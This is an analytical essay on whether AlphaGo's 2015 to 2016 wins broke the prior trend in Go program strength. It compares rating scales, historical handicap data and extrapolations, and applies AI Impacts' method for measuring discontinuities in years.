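# Was AlphaGo a discontinuity in the strength of Go programs?

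## Go ratings, Go programs and the AlphaGo matches

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround empty territory and capture each other's stones. Programmers have worked on the game since the 1960s. For most of that time their programs played badly, but by 2015 the best had reached the level of strong amateurs. In October of that year AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London company DeepMind, won all five formal games of a match against Fan Hui, a professional and the reigning European champion. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap.

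DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, who wrote one of the first Go programs in the 1970s, called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". In the British Go Association's *Computer beats Go professional in a five game whitewash* (2016), he wrote that he had expected programs to need at least five to ten more years to beat the top human players. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that Go players had expected programs to take "another 10 years or so" to reach professional level.

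Other commentators thought Diamond's description too strong. AlphaGo used far more hardware and had a larger team than earlier Go programs, and rival programmers were already adding neural networks to their own engines. These commentators thought the win came a few years early at most, and perhaps not early at all given the resources behind it. Part of this disagreement is about which scale to use, since the same jump in strength can look large on one and modest on another.

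### Ranks, stones and Elo points

Go beginners start at around 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur dan ranks then rise to about 7 dan for the strongest players. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9, and even a 1 dan professional is usually about as strong as the best amateurs. Fan Hui's rank of 2 dan professional is therefore well above 2 dan amateur.

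One amateur grade in Go is worth roughly one handicap stone. When a 3 dan plays a 1 dan, for example, the weaker player takes Black and places two handicap stones on the board before White's first move, and each side should then win about half the games. People who study Go programs often use the stone as their unit of strength. Professional grades are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which plots public games between humans and programs from 1989 on, treats a professional grade as a third of a stone and a 1 dan professional as a 6⅓ dan amateur. On this scale, a 9 dan professional equals a 9 dan amateur.

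An ordinary handicap of *n* stones is worth about *n* − ½ free moves, because White gives up the komi, the points White receives in an even game to make up for Black's first move. DeepMind's researchers kept the komi when they gave rival programs a four-stone start. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that four stones are then worth three free moves, rather than the three and a half they would be worth under the usual rules.

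Most program ratings from before 2016 come from KGS, an online server where people and programs played rated games. Crazy Stone and Zen, the two strongest commercial programs, had both reached 6 dan there. Pachi, the strongest program with openly published code, stood at 2 dan. The best version of darkforest, a newer program from Facebook's researchers, held 5 dan at about the time of DeepMind's announcement. *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond, 2016) describes the KGS scale as slightly weaker than the European one and rather stronger than the Japanese one, so that a KGS 3 dan would usually lose to a European 3 dan and beat a Japanese one.

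The other common measure is the Elo rating, which chess players also use. It gives each player a number, and the difference *D* between two players' numbers fixes the stronger one's chance of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For a gap of 230 points, dividing by 400 gives 0.575, and 10 to the power of −0.575 is about 0.27. The stronger player's chance of winning is therefore 1/1.27, or about 79%. A gap of 460 points raises it to 93%. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur dan on KGS. (The formula in their paper uses *e* instead of 10, which would make the chance for a 230-point gap 64%, but their own figure of 79% requires 10.) The formula uses only rating differences, so the scale needs a reference point, and DeepMind used Fan Hui's existing rating of 2908.

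There is no fixed conversion between Elo points and stones. The American Go Association's rating system gives a 1 kyu an 83% chance of beating a 2 kyu, while the European system gives 71%. By the formula above, that one-grade difference is about 280 points in the American system and 160 in the European. Some organisations also redefine the Elo point so that 100 of them equal one rank, which a contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018) blames for much of the confusion.

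DeepMind's own tournament does not fit the figure of 230 points per stone very well either. Crazy Stone finished with a rating of 1929 and Pachi with 1298. Their best KGS ranks were four grades apart, so the gap is about 158 points per grade. The comparison is rough, because the versions that earned the KGS ranks may differ from the ones DeepMind tested. But a given rating lead converts to nearly 50% more stones at 158 points per stone than at 230.

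The two scales give very different gaps between Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, and the programs that preceded AlphaGo. By computer-go.info's rule, a 2 dan professional equals a 6⅔ dan amateur, less than one stone above a program ranked 6 dan. On DeepMind's scale, Fan Hui was 979 points above Crazy Stone, which is more than four stones even at 230 points per stone. Some of the difference must come from matching ranks that different bodies award by different standards, which computer-go.info lists among the weaknesses of its data.

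### How a program chooses a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves. That makes some 10^360 possible sequences, compared with roughly 10^123 in chess. No computer can search more than a tiny fraction of either. Chess programs stop the search after some number of moves and score the position with a formula, but for decades nobody found a formula that worked well enough in Go.

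From 2006 Go programmers got round this with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing it out many times and counting the wins. The program keeps a tree of the continuations it has looked at so far, and repeats four steps:

1. It starts from the current position and follows the tree downwards. At each point it takes the move with the highest total of two numbers, the average result of earlier simulations through that move and a bonus for moves it has seldom tried.
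2. On reaching the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. It plays the game out from there to the end, using a fast and crude method of picking moves for both sides, and notes who won. This is a rollout.
4. It passes the result back up the path, updating the average and the number of visits for every move along the way.

After many thousands of rounds, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, because a move with few simulations can have a high average by luck.

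The rollouts are the weak point. A single rollout between two poor players is weak evidence of who is winning, and with 250 moves at every turn, a program can spend most of its effort on moves that no competent player would consider. The better programs before AlphaGo dealt with the second problem by learning from expert games which moves looked plausible, but they used simple models that matched small patterns of stones.

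AlphaGo's policy network does the same job, but it is a deep neural network, a learned function with many layers. It takes in the whole board and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong KGS players, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44%. For its rollouts, AlphaGo also has a small pattern-based model of the older kind, which predicts the human's move only 24% of the time but takes about two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths for the policy network. AlphaGo therefore runs the policy network once for each position that enters the main part of the tree, and stores the result.

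The stored probability then feeds into the bonus in step 1. Silver and colleagues make the bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for a move and *N* is the number of visits so far. If the network gives one move 40% and another 5%, the favourite's bonus is eight times as large at first, so the search tries it first. After nine visits, the favourite's bonus has shrunk to a tenth of its original size and is smaller than the other move's. The search will now try the other move unless the favourite's results have been clearly better. The policy network therefore influences where the search looks without ruling out any move.

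The value network handles the other problem, judging a position. It has nearly the same structure, but it outputs a single number, an estimate of who will win. When DeepMind's researchers trained it on complete human games, it largely memorised how each game had ended, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated 30 million games by computer and trained the network on one position from each, which made the two errors almost equal, at about 0.23.

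Silver and colleagues produced those games with a second copy of the policy network, which they had improved by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games, but the weaker original worked better inside the search. They suggest this is because human players spread their choices over several promising moves, whereas the stronger copy concentrates on a single best one, and a search needs candidates to compare.

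AlphaGo scores each new position twice, once with the value network and once with a rollout, and gives the two scores equal weight. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) describes the overall effect as a narrower and shallower search. The policy network reduces the number of moves to consider, and the value network evaluates positions so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did against the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s.

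None of AlphaGo's techniques was wholly new in 2015. Tree search was standard, and other groups had already trained deep networks to predict Go moves. DeepMind's researchers got a network that predicts moves and one that evaluates positions to work together in a single search.

### The matches, 2015 to 2017

"AlphaGo" refers to a series of programs, and the later ones were far stronger than the one that beat Fan Hui. Except for the date and result of the Ke Jie match, the version names and details below come from Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero.

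| Version | Date | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Top professionals, online | 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Master | May 2017 | Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | 3–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 (announced) | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
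| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 (announced) | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |

AlphaGo and Fan Hui played one formal and one informal game each day from 5 to 9 October. In the formal games each player had an hour, followed by three periods of 30 seconds, while the informal games had only the 30-second periods. Fan Hui had chosen these conditions, and both sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match. Fan Hui won two of the informal games. In the same month Zen, a program ranked 6 dan on KGS, lost a match 3–1 to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, which gives some idea of how strong other programs were.

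The formal games sound closer than 5–0 in Manning's account, published with Diamond's history in the *British Go Journal*. AlphaGo won the first by a couple of points. In the third, it gave away a large corner, and Manning thought it was in a bad position until Fan Hui made an overplay that Manning calls catastrophic. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who went through the games, thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan Hui but could not tell by how much.

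The ratings have the same problem. DeepMind used all ten games to place AlphaGo on its scale relative to a human. AlphaGo won eight, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, and the published ratings put the version that played Fan Hui 232 points above him. If Fan Hui had won one more game, the formula would have given a lead of about 150 points, and if he had won one fewer, about 380. The programs' ratings relative to one another rest on many more games, so the main uncertainty is how the programs as a group compare with human players.

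Opinion was divided about whether AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out to Conn (2016, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*) that the world's best players were much stronger than Fan Hui, but he would not predict that they would stay ahead of machines for long. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program had solved draughts, said he would bet on Lee. AlphaGo beat Lee in Seoul five months after its match with Fan Hui.

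The version that played in Seoul, however, had larger networks, which DeepMind had trained for longer. Its value network had also learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself with the full search, while the earlier value network had learned from games that the policy network played without search. Any comparison of AlphaGo with the older trend therefore has to specify the version, because five months of work separate the first two, and that work counts as progress too.

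Around the turn of 2017, an anonymous player named Master began beating professionals on Tygem and FoxGo, two online Go servers. The Chinese professional Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, to any human who could beat it. Master played 60 games without a loss, though Scientific American reported that some accounts scored one game as a tie because the opponent's internet connection had failed. DeepMind then confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo. The games were played online without formal match conditions, so they are weaker evidence than a match in person, but the record leaves little doubt that Master was stronger than its opponents.

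AlphaGo retired from competition after beating Ke Jie of China, its last human opponent (British Go Association, *AlphaGo*). Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, takes 2017 as the year when programs passed the best humans. She argues that three wins over Ke Jie do not prove that AlphaGo was the better player, but that AlphaGo Zero later won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played him. If that version would have beaten Ke Jie in even 11% of games, AlphaGo Zero should beat him more than half the time.

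AlphaGo Zero was also trained differently. Earlier versions started by imitating human games, while AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. It combines the policy and value networks into a single network and uses no rollouts. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same time limits as in Seoul. The instance that beat Master was a second, larger one that trained for 40 days.

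Ratings for these later versions need some caution, since no human could give them a competitive game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when they calculated the ratings, because ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo are unrealistically high. A later version can improve more against its predecessor than against other opponents. The versions of October 2015 and March 2016 matter most for comparing AlphaGo with earlier programs, because both have results against human professionals and the first also played Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi.

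Whether AlphaGo was Diamond's "sudden jump" or arrived more or less on time depends on how fast Go programs were improving before 2016 and how far AlphaGo was ahead of that trend, measured in years of progress at the old rate. If the gap is real, its cause still has to be identified, because AlphaGo combined more computing power, a larger and better funded team, and new methods.

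## How Go programs improved before 2016

Grace (2013) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. She wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to find out how quickly and smoothly algorithms improve in general, and she calls it a collection of first glances. It came out two years before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, so she can't have chosen the rate to make AlphaGo look early or late.

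At one stone a year, Go programs would take thirty years to go from 25 kyu, near the bottom of the scale, to 6 dan. In a later study, Grace puts programs at human beginner level before 1987, and by 2012 the best had reached 5 or 6 dan. Those two points give an average gain of roughly one stone a year, but they don't show whether progress was steady. Checking that requires the shorter series of data that Grace collected.

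### The data behind one stone a year

The oldest results from organised play come from the Ing Cup, an annual tournament for Go programs that ended in 2000. The winner went on to play inseis, young trainee professionals from Taiwan, who gave it a large handicap. The sponsor offered one prize for each handicap. Once a program had won a prize by taking most of its games, the next prize required winning with two stones fewer. The list of games on computer-go.info gives these challenges:

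| Year | Program | Handicap | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 stones | won 3–0 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | lost 0–3 |
| 1993 | HandTalk | 15 | lost 1–2 |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | lost 0–3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 15 | won 2–1 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | 13 | won 2–1 |
| 1996 | HandTalk | 11 | lost 0–3 |
| 1997 | HandTalk | 11 | won 2–1 |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | 9 | lost 0–3 |
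| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 | lost 0–3 |
| 2000 | Wulu | 9 | lost 0–3 |

Grace reads this as uneven progress of a bit under one stone a year. The record went from 17 stones to 13 in 1995 alone, then did not improve in the last three years. Some of the unevenness comes from the prizes, which would have made even a program that improved by exactly one stone a year seem to stand still and then gain two stones at once. The opponents also changed. In 1993 they were three 12-year-olds ranked 3 dan, although computer-go.info puts inseis in general at about 6 dan, and in 1995 they were a nine-year-old and two ten-year-old youth champions. The challenges therefore support a rate of roughly one stone a year in the 1990s, but they are weak evidence about any single year.

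Two sets of estimates go back further, to the 1980s. One is by David Fotland, who wrote the program Many Faces of Go, and the other is from Sensei's Library, a wiki that Go players edit. Both record what people in the field believed about the strength of programs. Fotland warned Grace's readers not to rely on the early figures, because programs seldom entered human tournaments in those years and so had no ratings. For the first two of her three decades, Grace relies largely on these estimates and the Ing games.

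The data improve from 2005, when programs began to play rated games on KGS. Grace recorded the ratings of the programs that entered three series of KGS computer tournaments. Each rating is based on all of a program's games on the server, and many entrants had played too few games to have a rating. Her graph for 2009 to 2013 shows only programs that held a dan rank at some point.

She also followed one program, Zen19, a version of Zen, from 2009 to 2013. She averaged its ratings each month from the times it played tournament games, and compared these averages with archived pieces of the server's continuous record. Its rating rose by close to one dan a year. A separate list on Sensei's Library, which counts a rank only when a program has held it for 20 rated games in a row, shows about the same rate.

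The dates on which any program first held a given rank suggest faster progress. yoyoma, a contributor to the Go forum Life in 19x19, recorded several of these dates as they happened. *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (yoyoma, 2010) reported in August 2010 that Zen19 was the first program to hold 3 dan, as it had been for 1 and 2 dan. A version called Zen19D reached 5 dan in June 2011 and 6 dan in March 2012. The rise from 3 to 6 dan took 19 months, a rate of nearly two grades a year.

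However, Zen19D had the advantages of running on a cluster of six PCs and playing with only 15 seconds a move, a pace that suits programs better than people. In the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, yoyoma wrote that programs were typically about one stone weaker when each side had half an hour and a longer overtime. Zen's own team rated Zen19D at 5 dan for fast games and 4 dan for longer ones. A separate account for slower games reached 5 dan in January 2012, about half a year after the fast one. So part of the three-grade difference came from comparing programs under different conditions.

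Grace warns of the same problem with hardware. People could run a KGS program on any machine, and they tended to use better ones for important competitions. More hardware over time would make programs seem to improve faster than their code did, but differences in hardware can also hide improvements in the code. In August 2008 the French program MoGo beat Myungwan Kim, an 8 dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap, running on a supercomputer with 800 nodes of four cores each. In March 2012 Zen needed only four stones to beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9 dan professional. According to the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012), Zen ran on four PCs and won by 20 points. It had fewer than a hundredth as many cores as MoGo, though they were faster.

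### Wedd's graph of games against people

Nick Wedd, the webmaster of computer-go.info, plotted the strength of leading programs from their games against people of known rank. He used public games on the full board and left out those with handicaps of 18 stones or more. A game shows only who won, so it gives a limit on the program's strength rather than an exact value. Wedd draws these limits as ribbons.

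He positions each game's ribbon by subtracting the handicap from the human's rank. If the program won, it was probably not much weaker than the resulting level, so a black ribbon runs from one stone below that level to the bottom of the graph. If the human won, a white ribbon runs from one stone above that level to the top. The ribbons are partly transparent, so several games at about the same date make a darker or lighter patch. The program's likely strength lies in the gap between the black and white ribbons.

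HandTalk's three games at the end of 1997 show how this works. Wedd counts the inseis as 6 dan, and a 6 dan who gives 11 stones is playing at the level of a 6 kyu. HandTalk won two of the games, which puts two black ribbons on top of each other from 7 kyu down. It lost one, and a single white ribbon goes from 5 kyu up. (By Wedd's own rule that *n* stones are worth *n* − ½, the level would be 5½ kyu.)

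Wedd puts amateurs and professionals on one scale by counting each professional grade as a third of a stone and assuming that a stone means the same at every level. On this scale Takemiya, a 9 dan professional, counts as a 9 dan amateur, so Zen's win against him with a four-stone handicap puts Zen at about 5½ dan. This is close to Zen's 6 dan rank in fast games on KGS that month. However, the scale gives all 9 dan professionals the same rating, from veterans to the reigning champion.

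Wedd lists three weaknesses in his data. The hardware ranges from two-core laptops to the 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips that AlphaGo used in October 2015. He treats ranks from different national and online systems as equal. A "leading program" may have been about a grade weaker than the best one of its day.

A more serious caveat in his list of games is that someone who plays the same program many times can learn its weaknesses and improve his results by nine stones or more. Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu who had done this with HandTalk, beat it in 1998 while giving it 17 stones. That result puts HandTalk below 21 kyu on Wedd's scale, whereas the inseis' games of the previous year had put it near 6 kyu. Gailly played the retail version, which may have been weaker than the one that won the prize, but according to computer-go.info his practice mattered more. Programs became harder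 to exploit after 2006 because their play had a large random element, so the same trap did not work every time.

The early ratings therefore depend heavily on who played the programs. If the inseis had prepared as Gailly did, the 1990s programs would have looked many stones weaker and the later improvement larger.

### Whether a straight line fits

Wedd's rules make it possible to compare the rate of progress in different periods. The table below counts inseis as 6 dan and a handicap of *n* stones as *n* − ½. The strengths come from the best wins by a program, except in the last row, which uses the dates when a program first held 6 and 7 dan on KGS.

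| Period | Strength at the start | Strength at the end | Stones per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to November 1997 | 11½ kyu | 5½ kyu | 1.0 |
| November 1997 to August 2008 | 5½ kyu | 1 kyu | 0.4 |
| August 2008 to March 2012 | 1 kyu | 5½ dan | 1.5 |
| March 2012 to January 2016 | 6 dan | 7 dan | 0.3 |

Go programs improved by an average of about 0.7 stones a year from 1991 to 2016, and Grace's figure of one stone a year fits only the first of these periods. Each figure is based on only a few games, and a single lucky win can move an endpoint by a stone. An error of that size barely changes the rate for the 11 years from 1997. It changes the rate for the three and a half years from 2008 by about 0.3 stones a year, but that rate would still be well above the rates before and after.

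Processors kept doubling in power every two years, but from about 2000 to 2006 this did little for Go programs, according to computer-go.info. Chess programs could use the extra speed to look further ahead. Go has about 250 possible moves a turn, so looking one move further along every line takes eight doublings, or 16 years. A clever search can skip many lines, but Go programs still had no good formula for scoring the positions a search reached. Progress was slow because it had to come from programmers improving their programs by hand.

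In September 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the search method known as UCT, which became the standard way of choosing which moves to simulate in Monte Carlo tree search. Araki (荒木, 2017), in *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ*, a doctoral thesis on Go programs, gives the exact formula for a move's average result plus its bonus. For each move *i*, the program calculates

UCB*ᵢ* = *w*ᵢ + *C* √(ln *n* / *n*ᵢ)

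and simulates the move with the highest value. Here *w*ᵢ is the share of simulations through that move that ended in a win, *n*ᵢ is the number of those simulations, *n* is the total for all moves in the position, and *C* is a constant that the programmer sets by experiment. Suppose *C* is 1 and a program has run 100 simulations. One move has won 55% of its 80, and another 45% of its 20. The first scores 0.55 + 0.24 = 0.79 and the second 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93, so the program looks at the second move again, in case its poor record was bad luck.

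The rule comes from the problem of playing a row of slot machines whose odds are unknown. A player who always puts the next coin in the machine with the highest value will, in the long run, do as well as theory allows. In a Go program, extra simulations therefore keep improving the choice of move, and a programmer can spread them over many processors. *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, the abstract of a talk, describes this as the first time a Go program's strength scaled with hardware. It also says that people were in some ways doomed from then on, since faster machines would keep making the programs stronger.

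Araki's history of the field suggests that 2006 was itself a break in the trend. He puts the best programs of 2005 below the average amateur and describes a rapid rise to strong amateur level from 2006 to 2012. If nearly all the progress between 1997 and 2008 came after UCT was introduced in 2006, programs gained four or five stones in two years, more than twice the old rate.

But that did not take them above the older trend. If programs had kept gaining one stone a year after HandTalk's win in 1997, they would have been about 6 dan by August 2008, when MoGo's win implied a strength of about 1 kyu. They would have been nearly 10 dan by March 2012, when Zen's win implied 5½ dan. On these figures, UCT closed part of the gap that had opened during the slow years. It sped up progress, and the gain was spread over about six years as other programmers added refinements.

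The weak point of this argument is the 1997 figure. If HandTalk was 15 kyu when it won its last prize, the same extrapolation would give only about 4 kyu in 2008, three or four stones below MoGo. Gailly's games make this quite possible. The evidence for faster improvement after 2006 is good, because KGS provides better data and programs played many games against professionals. Judging whether there was also a jump in 2006 depends on ratings from the 1990s that nobody can now make more accurate.

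### The slowdown after 2012

Go programs were still improving quickly in early 2012. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, a February 2012 post on a futurist mailing list, estimated that about 105 active American players, possibly fewer, were stronger than Zen19. It added that Asia had many players far above Zen19's level.

Zen19D reached 6 dan the next month, and yoyoma (2012) asked the forum in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* how long a program would take to hold 7 dan. Of the 27 people who voted, 22 said less than two years. One contributor wrote that even two years would be a major slowdown. Two voters expected more than five years, and nobody chose three to five. Reaching 7 dan took three years and ten months. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen whose programmers had reportedly added neural networks, did so on 28 January 2016, the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win.

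A KGS rank is an imperfect measure of strength at this level. Few players there held 7 dan, and Zen19X had at first earned its rank mostly in handicap games against much weaker opponents. A program might have improved between 2012 and 2015 without rising in rank.

The handicap in games against professionals fell from nine stones in 2008 to four in 2012, and then stopped falling. In March 2013 Yoshio Ishida, a 9 dan professional, gave four stones to Crazy Stone and to Zen, and won one of the two games. A year later Norimoto Yoda did the same and also won one. In March 2015 Cho Chikun gave four stones to the Korean program DolBaram and lost, but he beat Crazy Stone when he gave it three.

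The programs' results later in 2015 were, if anything, worse. Ping-Chiang Chou, a 6 dan professional, beat Zen twice when he gave it a four-stone handicap and lost only when he gave it five. In November, a month after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui without a handicap, the 7 dan professional Lian Xiao beat DolBaram when he gave it four stones and again when he gave it five, and lost when he gave it six, according to computer-go.info.

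People in the field noticed that progress had stalled. On a poster for a public game in spring 2015, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wrote that Go programs were still only about amateur 5 or 6 dan, while shogi programs already matched professionals (JSAI 2015). Zen lost the game to Miori Shimosaka, a 2 dan professional, with a three-stone handicap. On Wedd's scale, a 5 dan program should have won. Araki writes that Go programs hardly improved from about 2012 to 2015, and notes that Zen's rank barely moved from 5 dan in that time.

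His thesis began in 2013 as an attempt to end the stall, and his account of the problem suggests why it lasted. Programs still judged positions by playing them out with crude moves, and the obvious improvement, using stronger moves, did not always help. Sylvain Gelly and David Silver, who later led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, had earlier compared two methods of choosing the moves in a simulation. One method clearly beat the other in direct play, but a full program won more games when it used the weaker one. A search depends on the average result of its simulations being right, and a method can play well while making errors that skew that average in one direction.

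Silver and Gerald Tesauro had therefore tried to train the simulations so that their average result matched the judgement of a stronger program. This worked on 5×5 and 6×6 boards, but when another group tried it on a 9×9 board, the program's results against a standard opponent hardly improved. Araki trained his simulations to make the search choose the same moves as experts, and got steady gains on 5×5 problems. Neither method had reached the full board when neural networks replaced them.

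Hardware kept improving throughout these years, and UCT could still use it. If faster machines alone had been enough, as the talk on computer Go trends implied, the handicaps should have kept falling. Grace had already found that each doubling of computing power added less strength than the one before.

### Extrapolating to professional strength

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya and a medal-winning shogi program (Chessprogramming wiki, *Hiroshi Yamashita*), extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Grace's rate of one stone a year and Wedd's scale also give 2015. The best program in 2011 was 5 dan in fast games and top professionals are 9 dan, so closing the gap would take four years.

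Some contributors to the 2011 forum thread were more cautious. One called the progress stunning but guessed that better-than-human play was perhaps ten years away. Others doubted that tree search would ever play at that level, because some professional moves only make sense to a player who has read more than 20 moves ahead.

A reader who wanted to repeat the calculation in 2012 needed three numbers: the program's current strength *S*, the yearly gain *r*, and the date *t*. The program reaches 9 dan at

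*t* + (9 − *S*) / *r*

The programs' strength was the hardest figure to estimate. A cautious reader would have used the 4 to 5 dan ranks that programs held in slower games. At a gain of one stone a year, a 5 dan program would reach 9 dan in 2016 and a 4 dan program in 2017. Starting from Zen19D's rank of 6 dan in fast games gives 2015. All three dates assume that stones stay equally hard to gain as a program approaches the best players.

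By the beginning of 2015, programs had barely improved for three years, which pushed each of these dates back by three years even if the old rate resumed at once. The slowdown also gave people less reason to expect that rate to return. The table gives the year in which a program would reach 9 dan under several assumptions. The rate of 0.8 is the average from MoGo's win in August 2008 to the beginning of 2015, when programs were still at 5½ dan. The rate of 0.3 is the gain on KGS from 2012 to January 2016, which nobody could have known in 2015.

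| Start of forecast | Stones per year | From 4 dan | From 5 dan | From 6 dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.0 | 2017 | 2016 | 2015 |
| 2015 | 1.0 | 2020 | 2019 | 2018 |
| 2015 | 0.8 | 2021 | 2020 | 2018 |
| 2015 | 0.3 | 2031 | 2028 | 2025 |

Many people in the field expected something close to the last row. *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (2016), an article about AlphaGo in the magazine of Japan's Information Processing Society, recalls that after Cho Chikun's games in March 2015, programs still seemed at least three stones weaker than professionals, and people thought a win without a handicap was about ten years away. Closing a three-stone gap in ten years would take a gain of 0.3 stones a year, which is close to the recent slow rate but not to the rate over the longer record.

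The longer record gave some reason to expect faster progress. Grace's average of one stone a year includes the slow years before 2006, after which programs improved faster than they had before. But that recovery needed a new search method, and nobody could predict from a linear trend when the next one would arrive. Deep neural networks were a candidate by late 2014, when programmers had started to try them in Go, but they had not yet reduced the handicaps that programs needed.

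Yamashita's date was nearly right. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol the following March. But the programs whose progress he had extrapolated were still far below that level. In February 2016 Zen, by then ranked 7 dan on KGS, had a four-stone handicap when it beat Atsushi Ida, an 8 dan professional. AlphaGo's win over Lee came close to the dates forecast in 2012 for a program to reach top professional strength, and at least two years before any of the dates forecast in 2015.

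## What counts as a discontinuity in a trend

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence is likely to develop, measures discontinuities in years. Between 2015 and 2020, its researchers searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, from the size of ships to the power of explosives, to find out how common they are. Grace, who had earlier estimated that Go programs gained about a stone a year, was one of the four main authors.

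In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a discontinuity is sudden progress well beyond what the past trend would lead one to expect. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

size = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value

In the researchers' example, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and the last value, five years ago, was 600 units. A new development now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

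AI Impacts records jumps of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred years large. The formula does not include the cause of a jump, so one that came from a large budget counts as much as one that came from a new idea.

### Choosing the trend

The result depends on which past values go into the calculation. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the past rate as the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch of data that the researcher thinks represents the trend. AI Impacts assumes steady or exponential growth unless the data clearly show something else. After two jumps in a row, it usually starts a new, faster trend and compares a third jump with that trend instead of the old one.

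Different curves can give very different answers. The *Great Eastern*, a huge British steamship of 1858, was about 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster. Nuño Sempere had the same problem with the fastest trip around the world in a separate investigation for the project. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit is one year early if progress is measured in hours saved, but 27½ years early if every halving of the time counts equally.

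Go has this problem too, since measuring strength in stones can lead to a different answer than measuring it in Elo points. The choice of past rate matters even more. Programs gained 0.4 stones a year from 1997 to 2008 and 1.5 stones a year from 2008 to 2012, so a gain of five stones is over 12 years of progress at the earlier rate but little more than three at the later one.

The slowdown after 2012 makes the size of a discontinuity harder to measure. AI Impacts subtracts the years that have passed, so a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once has no discontinuity. But the result depends on which earlier value the jump is measured from. Suppose a rating rises from 0 to 100 in ten years, stays there for three, and reaches 150 in the fourth. Measured from the last time the record improved, the jump is five years of progress in four years,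 so it is one year early. Measured from the previous year's rating, it is 6½ years of progress in one year, so it is 5½ years early, because the three flat years lower the average rate to 7.7 points a year. AI Impacts has used both approaches. Its chess study takes the best rating at the end of every year, while its airspeed study uses only new records.

The researchers also judge whether each discontinuity is "robust", meaning a clear break from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or scattered, a new point can be far from the trend line without being very surprising. This test is hard to pass in Go because the record of programs' strength is uneven.

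AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, in 20 of the trends. Of these discontinuities, 39 were large, but only 20 were robust. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these figures are more like an upper limit for technology in general. Grace (2020), summarising the project, called much of the data somewhat unreliable but expected the broad outlines to be correct.

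Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 were in features of products, such as the size of ships. The researchers classed six other trends as measures of how well a product serves its main purpose, and these had only two discontinuities in total, neither large. A Go program's rating seems to belong in this second category, which is some reason to expect a smooth trend, although six trends is a small sample.

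### Chess and image recognition

Chess is the closest comparison AI Impacts completed. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, over thousands of games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the top rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and finds no discontinuity of ten years or more. The largest jump was four years, in 2008. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), dates the jump to 2007 and puts its size at slightly more than five years.

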